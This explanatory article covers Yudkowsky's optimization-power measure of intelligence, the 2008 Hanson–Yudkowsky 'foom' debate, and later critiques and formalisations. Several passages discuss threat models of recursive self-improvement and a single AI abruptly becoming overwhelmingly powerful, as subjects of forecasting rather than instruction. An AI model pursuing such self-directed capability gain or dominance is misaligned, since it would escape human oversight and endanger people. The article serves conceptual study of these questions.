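# Optimization power as a measure of intelligence, and the dispute over using it to predict AI progress

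## The dispute over how to reason about future AI

Optimization power is a measure of intelligence based on how improbable a mind's results would be if nothing were steering toward them. It applies equally to other processes that steer, such as natural selection. In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, used the idea to argue that an AI able to improve itself could advance very abruptly. The economist Robin Hanson objected that Yudkowsky was relying on untested concepts. He preferred concepts that economists had worked out over decades to explain growth and innovation.

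The dispute was over what to expect once AI systems do much of the work of improving AI. This has no full precedent. People have long used tools to make better tools, but people directed the work, and the human brain stayed much the same.

The case was hypothetical in 2008, but it now partly describes how AI companies operate. According to *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase by May, while people were still better at choosing which problems to work on. In November the evaluation group METR assessed the effect on the company's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's main finding that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an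 uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

A measured speedup is not enough to predict future AI progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Anthropic also describes a future in which the present curves flatten, though it thinks this unlikely. Internal data may not settle the matter either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Forecasting from such figures requires deciding which earlier processes, if any, AI progress resembles, and in what respects. Hanson and Yudkowsky spent most of their debate on that question.

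### Good's intelligence explosion

The idea of machines that improve machines is older than their debate. The British statistician I. J. Good published the best-known version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people could. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but he declined to guess what the later, machine-designed ones would contain.

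In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) states the argument as two premises and a conclusion. The first premise is that there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human. The second is that, if there is, there will be AI as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The conclusion is that there will be AI of this second kind. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which is supported by Good's chain, in which each machine can build a better one and does so. Chalmers adds that the argument assumes intelligence is a quantity that can be compared between systems. Optimization power is one candidate for that quantity.

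Good's chain doesn't specify how large each step is or how long it takes. Suppose the first machine improves on its designers by 10 points on some scale, the next adds 5 points, the next 2.5, and so on. Every machine is better than its maker, as Good requires, yet the total gain never reaches 20 points. An explosion occurs only if the steps don't shrink too fast or take too long. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how to estimate the size and duration of the steps in advance.

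### The debate of 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky both wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias, where they argued in a long series of posts in late 2008. Hanson taught economics at George Mason University and had spent nine years as a computer researcher. Yudkowsky had no comparable background in economics, and remarked that he had never thought his view of optimization ought to produce quantitative predictions. James Miller and Carl Shulman contributed guest posts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky was a research fellow, collected the exchange in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), with a transcript of a 2011 in-person debate and a later technical report by Yudkowsky. "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves its own capabilities very quickly.

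By Hanson's summary, he and Yudkowsky both expected machine intelligence to have almost unprecedented impact and risk, and both thought it would more likely than not arrive within a century. Both also regarded long-term historical trends as suggestive of the future, but not strongly so. They disagreed most about how likely it was that a single AI with hand-written code would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 percent and took Yudkowsky to put it above 10 percent.

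Hanson proposed treating the scenario as a case of growth. In general terms, he described a mostly autonomous system whose capacity depends mainly on its knowledge, and whose growth suddenly speeds up because a feedback channel has widened. Economists have studied this kind of growth at length, and Hanson argued that thousands of researchers had vetted the field's abstractions by applying them to other systems. In his view, the arrivals of humans, farming and industry are relevantly similar to the arrival of machine minds. Each began a new growth mode, a long period in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady rate. Based on these abstractions, he thought it "pretty unlikely" that a single AI would suddenly become superpowerful.

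Yudkowsky proposed to track optimization, meaning the work of hitting small targets in a large space of possibilities, whether the targets are good designs or desirable futures. He thought population and output were poor guides to it. For example, if a new kind of wolf spends 10 percent more energy a day but hunts 20 percent better, it can displace the old kind. With a fixed supply of prey, the number of wolves then falls, even though selection has produced a better hunter. Yudkowsky also held that the processes doing the optimizing, natural selection and then human brains, had kept nearly the same structure while their products improved. An AI that redesigned itself would change the structure of the optimizer, so he saw little reason to extend the old growth curves past that point. He claimed only loose, qualitative conclusions from this approach.

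Hanson objected that Yudkowsky had devised these abstractions himself, that few other analysts had adopted them, and that they had no record of successful use on varied events. Yudkowsky replied that the idea of an intelligence explosion went back to Good. Hanson answered that earlier descriptions were "pretty hand-wavy" compared with the detail usual in growth economics.

### Two definitions of abstraction

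Both men spoke of choosing abstractions, but they defined the word differently. For Hanson, an abstraction "neglects some details to emphasize others". His example was a hammer. Its length, the mass of its head and the energy it loses in recoil matter when working out how much energy it delivers. Its volume and mass matter when judging how easy it is to carry in a tool kit, and its texture and color balance matter when judging it as wall art. A hammer and a mask with similar texture and color are alike for decorating a wall but not for packing a bag. Hanson concluded that no feature is "deep" or "surface" in itself, and that an abstraction can only be good or bad for a particular purpose.

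Yudkowsky (2008) answered the next day in *Whence Your Abstractions?*, which defines an abstraction as a partition of possibility, a boundary drawn to "lump these things together for predictive purposes". He asked where each boundary came from. Some people draw one after noticing similarities, others after reasoning about causes. For example, one person may predict that Socrates will die from hemlock because other humans have. Another may never have seen anyone drink it, but predict his death from the way a compound in hemlock disrupts the junction between nerve and muscle.

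Yudkowsky also used the hammer example against Hanson. Volume and mass do not fully determine how hard a tool is to carry in a kit, because shape matters too. A thin pin ten feet long has little volume but is very awkward to pack. Anyone who hears this immediately corrects the list of features by picturing the packing. Yudkowsky took that as evidence that the features had been chosen using a causal picture all along.

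The two definitions of abstraction are formally similar. Describing a hammer only by its volume and mass puts it in a class with every object of the same volume and mass, and drawing a boundary around a class means ignoring some differences among its members. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about what justifies choosing a particular abstraction. Hanson looked to its past success on other cases, while Yudkowsky looked to an account of the causes at work. These justifications can also support each other, since a causal account gains credibility when it succeeds on many cases.

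One commenter on the blog observed that if Hanson's class of great transitions was very broad, so was Yudkowsky's class of optimization processes, which includes both natural selection and a human planner. The point is fair, because Yudkowsky had objected to one abstraction for covering "massively different things" while relying on another that does the same. Hanson replied that everything is new to people at some point, and that they always make sense of it with abstractions collected from older things.

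### How a grouping becomes a forecast

Yudkowsky thought that to use one word for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there". Hanson's list of past transitions shows why, because adding AI as the next item predicts its speed and roughly how evenly its gains will be shared before anyone has examined a fact about AI. The list consists of animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. Hanson projected from the statistics of those transitions that the next one would take a few years at most and leave a world economy that doubles every week to month. He also noted that farming and industry had spread their gains among competitors much more evenly than the first forms of life had, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily.

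Grouping AI with different past events gives a different forecast. Yudkowsky said the only event he would compare to the start of recursive self-improvement was the dawn of life. The first molecule that copied itself had no partners to trade improvements with, and every living thing descends from it. He added that he meant the comparison only as a guide to the size of the event, not as a basis for extrapolation. Even so, a reader who accepts it will find a single winner easier to imagine than a reader who starts from the spread of farming.

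Hanson had opened the debate with UberTool, an imaginary company whose tools improve one another in a closed loop until it can dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart's team, which demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart understood that computer tools could help people build computer tools faster, and he led a skilled team on that plan for years, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson inferred that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community, and asked why a small team of AI minds should do any better.

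Yudkowsky called the comparison "flabbergasting". He thought the important variable was how quickly a competitor uses its output to improve itself further, and he believed this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Both men accepted the facts about Engelbart. Those facts are evidence about AI only if AI research is similar enough to his laboratory, which the facts alone cannot establish.

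### Doubling times and bits

The two sides used different units. Hanson's forecasts are mostly about doubling times, the time a growing quantity takes to double. In a current example from Anthropic's figures, a Claude model in early 2025 could manage software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, and a year later a newer model managed twelve-hour tasks. That is three doublings in twelve months, or a doubling time of four months, compared with seven months in the earlier trend.

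Growth with a constant doubling time is exponential. An economy that doubled every month would be 4,096 times its original size after a year, since twelve doublings multiply it by 2¹². Yudkowsky used a wheelbarrow to explain how feedback produces exponential growth. If a laborer pushes the wheelbarrow at constant speed, a graph of its distance against time is a straight line. If its speed is instead proportional to the distance it has already covered, the graph is an exponential curve.

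Stronger feedback makes growth faster than exponential, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Chalmers quotes an example that Yudkowsky published in 1996. Suppose AI systems design the computers they run on, and computing speed doubles after every two years of their work. The first doubling takes two years. The AI systems then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … approaches four, so on paper infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The table compares this with slower kinds of growth whose first doubling also takes two years.

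| Size reached (start = 1) | Steady addition | Exponential growth | Shrinking doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 4 | 6 years | 4 years | 3 years |
| 8 | 14 years | 6 years | 3.5 years |
| 16 | 30 years | 8 years | 3.75 years |
| 1,024 | 2,046 years | 20 years | 3.996 years |

In symbols, if x is the size and k a constant, the three columns correspond to growth rates of k, kx and kx². Nothing physical can keep growing at the last rate indefinitely. Chalmers notes that the laws of physics impose limits, though he doubts that human thought is anywhere near them. He also distinguishes this "speed explosion" from Good's idea, because a machine can become faster without becoming cleverer. Yudkowsky later stopped endorsing the 1996 estimate and the hardware trend behind it. In 2008 he said only that progress ought to speed up if much faster minds did the engineering,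 and he left open whether it would grow exponentially or spike until it reached a physical limit.

Yudkowsky measured optimization power in bits. The base-2 logarithm of a number is how many doublings it takes to reach that number from 1, so log₂ 8 is 3. An event of probability p carries −log₂ p bits, which is how many halvings it takes to reach p from 1. A probability of 1/2 is therefore one bit, 1/4 is two bits, and 1/1,024 is ten. When independent probabilities multiply, their bits add, so a 1/4 chance followed by an unrelated 1/8 chance comes to 2 + 3 = 5 bits, or 1 in 32.

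Hanson used the same unit, bits, to express how confident he was in his forecast. He gave a probability of between 1/4 and 1/2 that the historical series of growth modes would not continue roughly as before, so a break in it would be "only one or two bits of surprise" for him. He rated the sudden takeover by a single AI below 1 percent, so it would be more than 6.6 bits of surprise. Yudkowsky gave it 10 percent or more, which would make it at most 3.3 bits for him.

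Yudkowsky applied bits to objects as well as forecasts. He wrote that before life began, an observer would have had to look through a trillion samples to expect to find anything with forty bits of optimization, because forty halvings reduce a probability to about one in 1.1 trillion.

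## How optimization power is measured

The measure predates the debate with Hanson by a few weeks. Yudkowsky sketched it in *Optimization* (September 2008) and gave a fuller account in *Measuring Optimization Power* (October 2008). It requires a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from worse to better without measuring how much better one is than another, and a baseline distribution, which gives the probability each outcome would have without optimization.

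### From a ranking to a number of bits

To apply the measure, take the outcome that occurred and find every outcome that ranks at least as high, including the one that occurred. Add up their baseline probabilities. The total is the chance of doing at least this well with nothing steering, and minus its base-2 logarithm is the optimization power of the process that produced the outcome:

OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome ranked at least as high as x)

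A process that reaches the 8th best of 1,024 equally likely outcomes scores 7 bits, because eight outcomes are at least that good and 8/1,024 is 1/128, or 2⁻⁷. Opening a safe with a million combinations, only one of which works, takes about 20 bits, because a random combination has a one-in-a-million chance of working and −log₂(1/1,000,000) is 19.9. The table lists other results for the 1,024 outcomes.

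| Rank reached | Share of outcomes at least as good | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1/1,024 | 10 |
| 2nd | 1/512 | 9 |
| 8th | 1/128 | 7 |
| 100th | about 1/10 | 3.4 |
| 512th | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1,024th | 1 | 0 |

The formula counts all outcomes at least as good as the one that occurred, because any particular outcome can be improbable. Thirty flips of a fair coin always produce a sequence with a probability of about one in a billion, even when nobody cares what the sequence is. Yudkowsky took the logarithm because the probabilities are usually tiny. Shuffling the letters of a book at random, for example, would take far more than a trillion tries to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's. A low score can easily be luck, since picking at random from the 1,024 outcomes yields about 1.4 bits on average.

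One reader applied the definition to a toy version of a Rubik's cube with eight positions, of which six are equally bad, one is better, and one is best. Reaching the best position scores 3 bits, and reaching the second best scores 2. Any of the six bad positions scores zero, because all eight positions are at least as good. If a machine works on three such puzzles and reaches the second-best position on two and the best on the third, it scores 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 bits, since bits from independent systems add. The reader found it odd that a machine should become more powerful by solving more puzzles, and proposed treating Yudkowsky's figure as the optimization exerted on one occasion. A machine's power would then be the average of that figure over the results it tends to produce. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) uses the same kind of average to score an action whose outcome is uncertain.

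The formula also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. The second-best of three outcomes gets the same score whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) objects that an AI's solution might be ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, in which case the AI would be nothing to fear.

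The obvious fix is to replace the ranking with utilities, which are numbers expressing how much better each outcome is. But utility scales, like Celsius and Fahrenheit, have no natural zero or unit, so a sound measure should not depend on which ones are chosen. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers setting the zero at the worst outcome, but the score then depends on how bad that outcome is, even if it has no chance of happening. The post does not find a satisfactory solution.

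Some current research uses a similar name for a different quantity. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study what happens when an AI optimizes for values slightly different from human ones. Their "optimizing power" is an input to the model, k, that controls how strongly the agent shifts probability toward outcomes it values. At k = 0, the baseline distribution does not change. In one version, the agent multiplies each outcome's probability by e^(k × value), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

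Their paper includes a railway junction with four possible switch settings, which people value at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0. The last setting causes a crash. If the settings start out equally likely and the agent shares these values, the two measures compare as follows.

| k | Probability of the best setting | Average optimization power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.85 bits |
| 1 | 35% | 1.08 bits |
| 10 | 88% | 1.87 bits |
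| No limit | 100% | 2 bits |

The number of bits cannot exceed 2 because the best result is one setting in four, while k has no upper limit. Cross and colleagues also allow an optimizer that reaches the best outcome as soon as k is above zero. The same k can therefore produce very different results in different optimizers, whereas the number of bits describes the result itself.

### Why design and natural selection both count

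Yudkowsky's example of an optimized object is a Toyota Corolla, which contains very roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Hardly any of the ways to arrange those atoms make a vehicle. Jumbling only the parts of the air conditioner would almost always leave a car without working air conditioning, which drivers would rank lower. Very few arrangements would therefore rank as high as the Corolla. Yudkowsky calls it optimized but not optimal, since other arrangements of the atoms would make faster or safer cars.

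The definition doesn't require thought or intention, so it also covers natural selection if designs are ranked by how well they reproduce. Audiences sometimes objected to Yudkowsky that creationists make the same kind of argument when they point out how unlikely it is that shaking a box of atoms would produce a rabbit. He agreed that this is astonishingly unlikely, but thought creationists overlook that natural selection, and not only design, can produce one. Natural selection keeps helpful chance mutations, which accumulate over billions of years.

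In *Worse Than Random* (2008), Yudkowsky uses a combination lock to show how much faster a search is when it retains partial successes. The lock has four steps with 20 possible numbers at each, which gives 160,000 combinations, or 17.3 bits. Trying them in order takes about 80,000 tries on average. If the lock clicked whenever a single number was right, a person could settle one number at a time and would need at most 80 tries. Both methods score 17.3 bits, because optimization power depends only on the result. Yudkowsky accounts for effort separately, by dividing optimization power by the resources used.

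He prefers "optimization process" to "optimizer" because often no single thing produces the result. Building a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science as well as a construction crew. He also excludes some processes that look purposeful. For example, one gene variant can displace a second, which displaces a third, which displaces the first. No ranking from worse to better fits this cycle, so a population that goes through it isn't optimizing anything.

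### Entropy relative to preferences

Yudkowsky also describes optimization as a fall in entropy relative to a preference ordering. Entropy here measures uncertainty about a system's state. If there are N equally likely states, the entropy is log₂ N bits, so the 1,024 outcomes in the first example have an entropy of 10 bits. An observer who learns only that the outcome was among the best eight is left with log₂ 8, or 3 bits. This 7-bit reduction equals the optimization power of reaching eighth place. In general, narrowing N equally likely outcomes to the best K removes log₂(N/K) bits.

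This seems to conflict with the second law of thermodynamics, under which the total entropy of an isolated system does not decrease. Yudkowsky resolves the conflict with the example of a switch that saves the world if set to 1 and destroys it if set to 0. Nobody knows the switch's position, so its entropy is one bit. Someone then forces it to 1. The bit of physical entropy the switch loses must go elsewhere, perhaps into a photon of waste heat that flies off into space, so total entropy does not fall. But people care about the switch and not the photon, so the uncertainty in the part of the world they care about has fallen by one bit.

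This works only for a mind that is indifferent to much of the universe. If a mind cared about the exact state of the waste heat as much as the state of the switch, it would lose as much order in the heat as it gained in the switch. Yudkowsky concludes that the second law of thermodynamics would prevent such a mind from optimizing at all.

A commenter asked whether a different mind could watch the same event and see a photon maximizer that hit a switch by accident. The formula allows this interpretation because it works with any preference ordering. Deciding which orderings are worth attributing to a system requires another test.

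### Inferring an optimizer from its results

Hanson raised the same difficulty in a comment on *Optimization*. Without limits on which preferences are plausible, he wrote, "we might explain any behavior as the optimization of some preferences", although he added that this seemed to cause little trouble in practice. The problem appears in the thirty coin flips, which score 30 bits if a mind wanted exactly the sequence that came up.

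Yudkowsky's test is whether positing a goal and a level of optimization power shortens the total description of what happens. It comes from Minimum Message Length, a formal version of Occam's razor in which the best hypothesis is the one with the shortest complete message, counting both the hypothesis and any data it leaves unexplained. For example, listing the results of thirty coin flips takes 30 bits. Adding the hypothesis that a mind wanted that sequence makes the message longer, because specifying the sequence still takes 30 bits and describing the mind takes a few more.

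In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky gives an example where assuming an optimizer helps with prediction. A friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict which way the car will turn at any intersection, but he can predict that it will reach the airport. Suppose, for illustration, that the city has 1,024 equally likely destinations and the friend makes ten trips from different places, all ending at the airport. Listing the destinations takes 100 bits. If saying that the friend wants to reach the airport and knows the way takes 30 bits, this description saves 70 bits. Yudkowsky calls this kind of saving an "epistemic profit". The observer uses part of the evidence to establish that there is an optimizer, work out its goal and estimate its power, and these conclusions should then predict the remaining evidence.

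Attributing a goal to a system can shorten the description of its behavior, but that isn't enough to justify the attribution, because a description without goals may work just as well. If a coin always lands heads, saying that it wants to land heads would compress a record of its flips, but saying only that it always lands heads compresses the record just as much. A goal adds something to the description when an observer can't predict the intermediate steps, particularly after disturbing the system, but can still predict a narrow final result. For example, no fixed list of turns leads to the airport from every part of the city, and a driver who meets a closed road will find another, but an observer who knows the driver's goal can still predict where the trip will end.

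One commenter proposed pinball as a counterexample. The ball's path is hard to calculate, yet it ends up in the hole at the bottom, so gravity would seem to count as highly intelligent by this measure. Others replied that a ball moved by gravity doesn't go uphill now in order to get further downhill later. If someone put a barrier around the hole, the ball would come to rest against it, because its path follows from what happens at each bumper, without reference to where it will end up.

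This test depends on the observer as well as the system. Yudkowsky accepts that a sufficiently powerful mind could predict a human brain as a set of moving parts, without referring to what the person wanted.

An observer may detect optimization without knowing its final goal. In *Recognizing Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines finding a machine on an alien planet, with meshing gears and flexible cables that superconduct at high temperatures. Its purpose is unknown, but gears transmit force and superconductors carry current, and both are useful for many purposes. Most random shapes would jam or fly apart if they turned against each other. Yudkowsky argues that inferring design still requires assuming that the aliens' goals have some order and don't change at random from moment to moment. Without that assumption, a clump of dirt would be as plausible a product of design as the machine.

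Several commenters thought this came close to William Paley's argument that living things, like a watch, must have had a designer. One of them pointed out that evolution, which isn't intelligent, has also produced gears and electrical conductors. The gears are evidence of an optimization process, but they aren't enough to show that the process was a mind.

### Tail probabilities and likelihood ratios

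Yudkowsky wrote that his measure "plugs directly into Bayesian updating", because it gives how improbable a result would be if no optimizer were present. A commenter objected that this repeats a common mistake about p-values. A p-value is the probability, assuming chance alone, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Bayesian updating instead requires a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the actual result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other.

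The commenter gave an example in which an outcome is evidence against an optimizer even though it would rarely occur without one. Suppose any optimizer that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, and the observed outcome scores 10 bits. Without an optimizer, the chance of doing at least that well is only 1 in 1,024. But an optimizer of that kind would never have scored as low as 10 bits, so the outcome is evidence that none was at work.

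The commenter granted that the inference works if an optimizer is equally likely to achieve any number of bits. Even then, the tail probability overstates the evidence. Chance produces a score between 10 and 11 bits about once in 2,048 tries. An optimizer equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 100 bits would land in that range once in 100 tries. A score in that range therefore favors the optimizer over chance by about 20 to 1, rather than the 1,024 to 1 implied by the tail probability.

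The objection is correct, but it applies to the use of bits as evidence and doesn't affect the definition. It also hardly weakens Yudkowsky's longer procedure, in which the observer estimates the optimizer's power along with its goal. Under a hypothesis that includes a 100-bit optimizer, describing a 10-bit outcome takes a very long message, so the message-length test would reject that hypothesis.

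Researchers at DeepMind and the University of Sussex later built an inference of this kind on likelihoods. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of describing a system. A "device" is a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an "agent" is something that pursues a goal, perhaps with occasional mistakes. They calculate how probable the observed behavior is under a weighted mixture of possible devices, M_d, and under a weighted mixture of possible agents, M_g. If both kinds of system are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives:

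P(agent, given the behavior) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

In the most general version, a device whose description is ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ˡ. Each extra bit halves the weight, so longer descriptions count against a hypothesis, as they do in Yudkowsky's test.

Their informal examples fit his treatment of the coin. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground leaves unexplained why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as the goal of keeping the room near a set temperature. The neural network that chose moves in the Go program AlphaGo is easier to describe as an agent, because its goal is to win at Go, while its mechanical description is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

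The researchers then tested the method on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. Treated as a device, the triangle chooses among four directions according to its last move and what is in front of it. There are 24 such situations, so there are 4²⁴ possible rules, and specifying one takes 48 bits. Specifying which balloon the triangle is heading for takes only 2 bits. The method classified some paths as a device's and others as an agent's. A triangle that changed its goal partway through could still count as an agent if it did so rarely. The method gives definite answers here because the researchers could list every goal and every rule in advance.

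### An ideal standard

Outside such small worlds, nobody can calculate optimization power. Measuring the optimization in a Corolla would require ranking all the arrangements of its atoms and assigning each a baseline probability. Yudkowsky conceded that exact optimization power is out of reach for "the vast majority of real-world problems". He called it a "gold standard" and compared it to Bayesian updating over every possible hypothesis, which is also impossible in practice but describes what workable methods approximate.

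*What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) argues that the definition just restates general Bayesian inference, applied to a vague idea of an optimization process, and that it can't help identify the pace of AI development. The second point is true of the formula by itself, because it scores an existing result and has no term for time. A forecast has to come from separate claims about how optimization processes change.

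## Whether the measure captures intelligence

An improbable result can come from wealth or patience as well as from intelligence. Yudkowsky therefore defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization" rather than as optimization power alone. Efficient means using few resources, and cross-domain means working on many kinds of problem, including unfamiliar ones. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can do the other's job. A person who watches both can learn to do both, and might build a dam with a honeycomb structure for extra strength. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only choose chess moves. Yudkowsky pointed out that if the rules had let Kasparov win by any means, Deep Blue could not have stopped him from kicking the computer off the table.

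In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky (2008) wanted a definition of intelligence that yields a quantity and is not tailored to humans. He compared using IQ to designing an airplane around a "Fly-Q" test based on the abilities of the average pigeon. The definition should also allow comparisons between minds with different goals and let an observer recognize intelligence without assuming a goal at the start. Finally, he wanted the results to make sense, so something that would fail to build a wooden wagon, even if it had hands and wanted one, should not get a very high score.

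### Dividing by resources

By Yudkowsky's figures, natural selection has had 3.85 billion years and the chance to run 10⁴⁴ experiments. He expected that human engineers given the same time and number of experiments would produce things far superior to biology, so he did not want a measure on which natural selection looked as intelligent as people. He first proposed dividing optimization power by the resources used.

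Hanson objected that dividing bits of optimization by computing operations "makes little sense", and Yudkowsky conceded that the method was very naive. Yudkowsky considered two minds working on the same kind of problem with the same goal. One achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations, and the other achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both score 40 bits per trillion operations, but Yudkowsky thought the second mind was probably better designed.

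A comparison with blind search supports him. If trying one random solution takes one operation, blind search typically finds a 40-bit solution in a trillion operations, so the first mind does no better than chance. Doubling the number of tries adds only one bit, so two trillion operations typically produce a 41-bit solution. The second mind's solution is about 550 billion times rarer than that. Dividing bits by operations can even favor random guessing. A single guess averages about 1.4 bits for one operation, some 35 billion times as many bits per operation as either mind achieves.

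Hanson proposed a production function instead, an equation that gives a system's output on a task as a function of its inputs and features. An analyst could then ask how much output rises when one input increases and the others stay the same. As a simple illustration, suppose that

bits achieved = log₂(operations) + h

where h is the head start that a good method has over blind search. The first mind has an h of about 0 and the second an h of about 39. Doubling the operations adds one bit for either mind, and the difference in ability appears separately in h.

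The illustration is easy because it has one task and one input. Hanson acknowledged that the hard part is grouping varied tasks and inputs into a few categories and deciding which features of a system count as its intelligence. He noted that even studying how people's output varies with IQ was difficult, though many researchers had done it. The equation also assumes that h stays the same at every budget. A commenter similarly pointed out that, in Yudkowsky's example, nobody has seen how either mind performs with the other's resources, and one of them might be unable to use more.

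Yudkowsky replied that Hanson's method also divides, since a rate of change is extra output divided by extra input. He then asked how production theory would handle minds in general. Mass production involves many interchangeable units, he argued, but ideas and designs are different because two copies of a file are worth about as much as one. Market prices put a common value on unlike things, but somebody has to work out the prices, and "a society with stupid hedge funds ends up with stupid valuations", he wrote. Hanson answered that prices at least help to group and measure inputs, which is harder without them.

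Yudkowsky also worried that an observer may not know what a mind wants or how well it uses its resources. If a mind would rather have two units of processing power than one unit of memory, an observer can't tell from that preference alone whether the processing power is more useful for the mind's purposes or the mind is bad at using memory. Yudkowsky concluded that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources, and some pairs of minds have no ranking.

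Hanson was right about the ratio, but his own method works best when analysts already know the task and can count the inputs, as in the economic models of research covered in a later section. It helps less with an unfamiliar mind whose goals they don't know.

In the discussion of researcher Stuart Armstrong's 2012 post *How to measure optimisation power*, a critic objected that exhaustive search, which tries every possibility in turn, would get the highest possible score. The reply was that the score depends on what a system achieves, and exhaustive search seldom finishes in time. An AI that faces destruction in a year scores zero if it is still searching when the year ends. The critic pointed out that ten minutes of exhaustive search would then get a different score from ten years of it. Optimization power therefore depends on the particular combination of program, hardware and available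 energy, so an algorithm by itself has no fixed amount of it.

### Improbable results that are easy to get

A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* described two tasks that each require an output of ten million bits. In the first, all the bits must be the same. Only two of the 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the bits must form an MP3 file of a pleasant song. Far more sequences qualify, so success scores fewer bits. Yet the second task is much harder than the first, which a few lines of code can complete.

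A commenter on Armstrong's post gave another pair of tasks with equal scores. One is subtraction, finding the number y that makes x + y equal z. The other is finding values for the variables in a logical formula that make the formula true. If each answer has 100 binary digits and only one answer is correct, success scores 100 bits in both cases. Subtraction is trivial, while no known method solves every such formula quickly. The commenter concluded that the chance of succeeding at random indicates little about how sophisticated an algorithm is.

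Yudkowsky replied that identical bits seem easy because people see the short solution at once and don't notice the work of inventing it. A searcher that can only submit sequences and learn whether each is right would find the identical bits harder to produce than a song, because fewer sequences are right. Another reader objected that this changes the task. If the searcher gets a graded score, such as the number of neighboring bits that differ, it can correct the sequence one place at a time and finish within about ten million tries. The identical bits are then much easier than the song again.

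Improbability measures difficulty only for blind search. Yudkowsky accepted that, apart from this base case, no problem is easy or hard in an absolute sense. For example, natural selection moves down a smooth slope in small steps, while a person can calculate the slope and curvature and jump ahead. He preferred to ask how hard it is to find an algorithm that searches a given space well. In his view, the human notion of "impressiveness" is best built from the more basic notion of optimization, so the two need not agree on every task.

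He also found it more natural to speak of optimized performance over many problems than over one, since a single output may fail the message-length test. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes a measure called "intelligence density", which compares how many independent outputs a system can produce with the length of the system's description. A lookup table needs a new entry for every answer, so its description grows with the number of answers it can give. A short program that does arithmetic on numbers of any size has a much higher density. A program that can only print ten million identical bits would score poorly, however improbable that output is.

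### The choice of baseline

Reaching the 8th best of 1,024 equally likely outcomes scores 7 bits. If the baseline instead gives the top eight outcomes half the probability, the same process reaching the same outcome scores 1 bit.

Treating all outcomes as equally likely is an obvious baseline for dice or combination locks, but a less obvious one when outcomes vary continuously. Suppose a machine cuts square tiles up to 2 meters wide, and larger tiles are better. If all widths are equally likely, a tile 1 meter wide scores 1 bit, because half of the possible widths are at least that large. If all areas are equally likely, the same tile scores only 0.42 bits, because three quarters of the possible areas, which run from 0 to 4 square meters, are at least that large. An early reader raised this problem with Yudkowsky, noting that real solutions are not discrete and can't simply be counted.

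A baseline can also be defined in several ways, such as by what happens if a system acts at random, does nothing, or is removed. These can differ, since a video game character doesn't start moving at random when the player walks away. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses random action. Its "optimization pressure" controls how far an agent may depart from a uniform distribution over policies, which are complete rules for choosing actions. A uniform distribution over policies usually doesn't produce a uniform distribution over outcomes, because many policies can lead to the same outcome.

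In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one critic observed that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. A baseline could reflect this by making tacos less likely in the desert, but the critic thought finding the right baseline was then "the entire problem", because it requires knowing in advance what makes some tasks harder than others. Another critic suspected that a system would seem to optimize less as an observer learned more about it, because its results would become less surprising.

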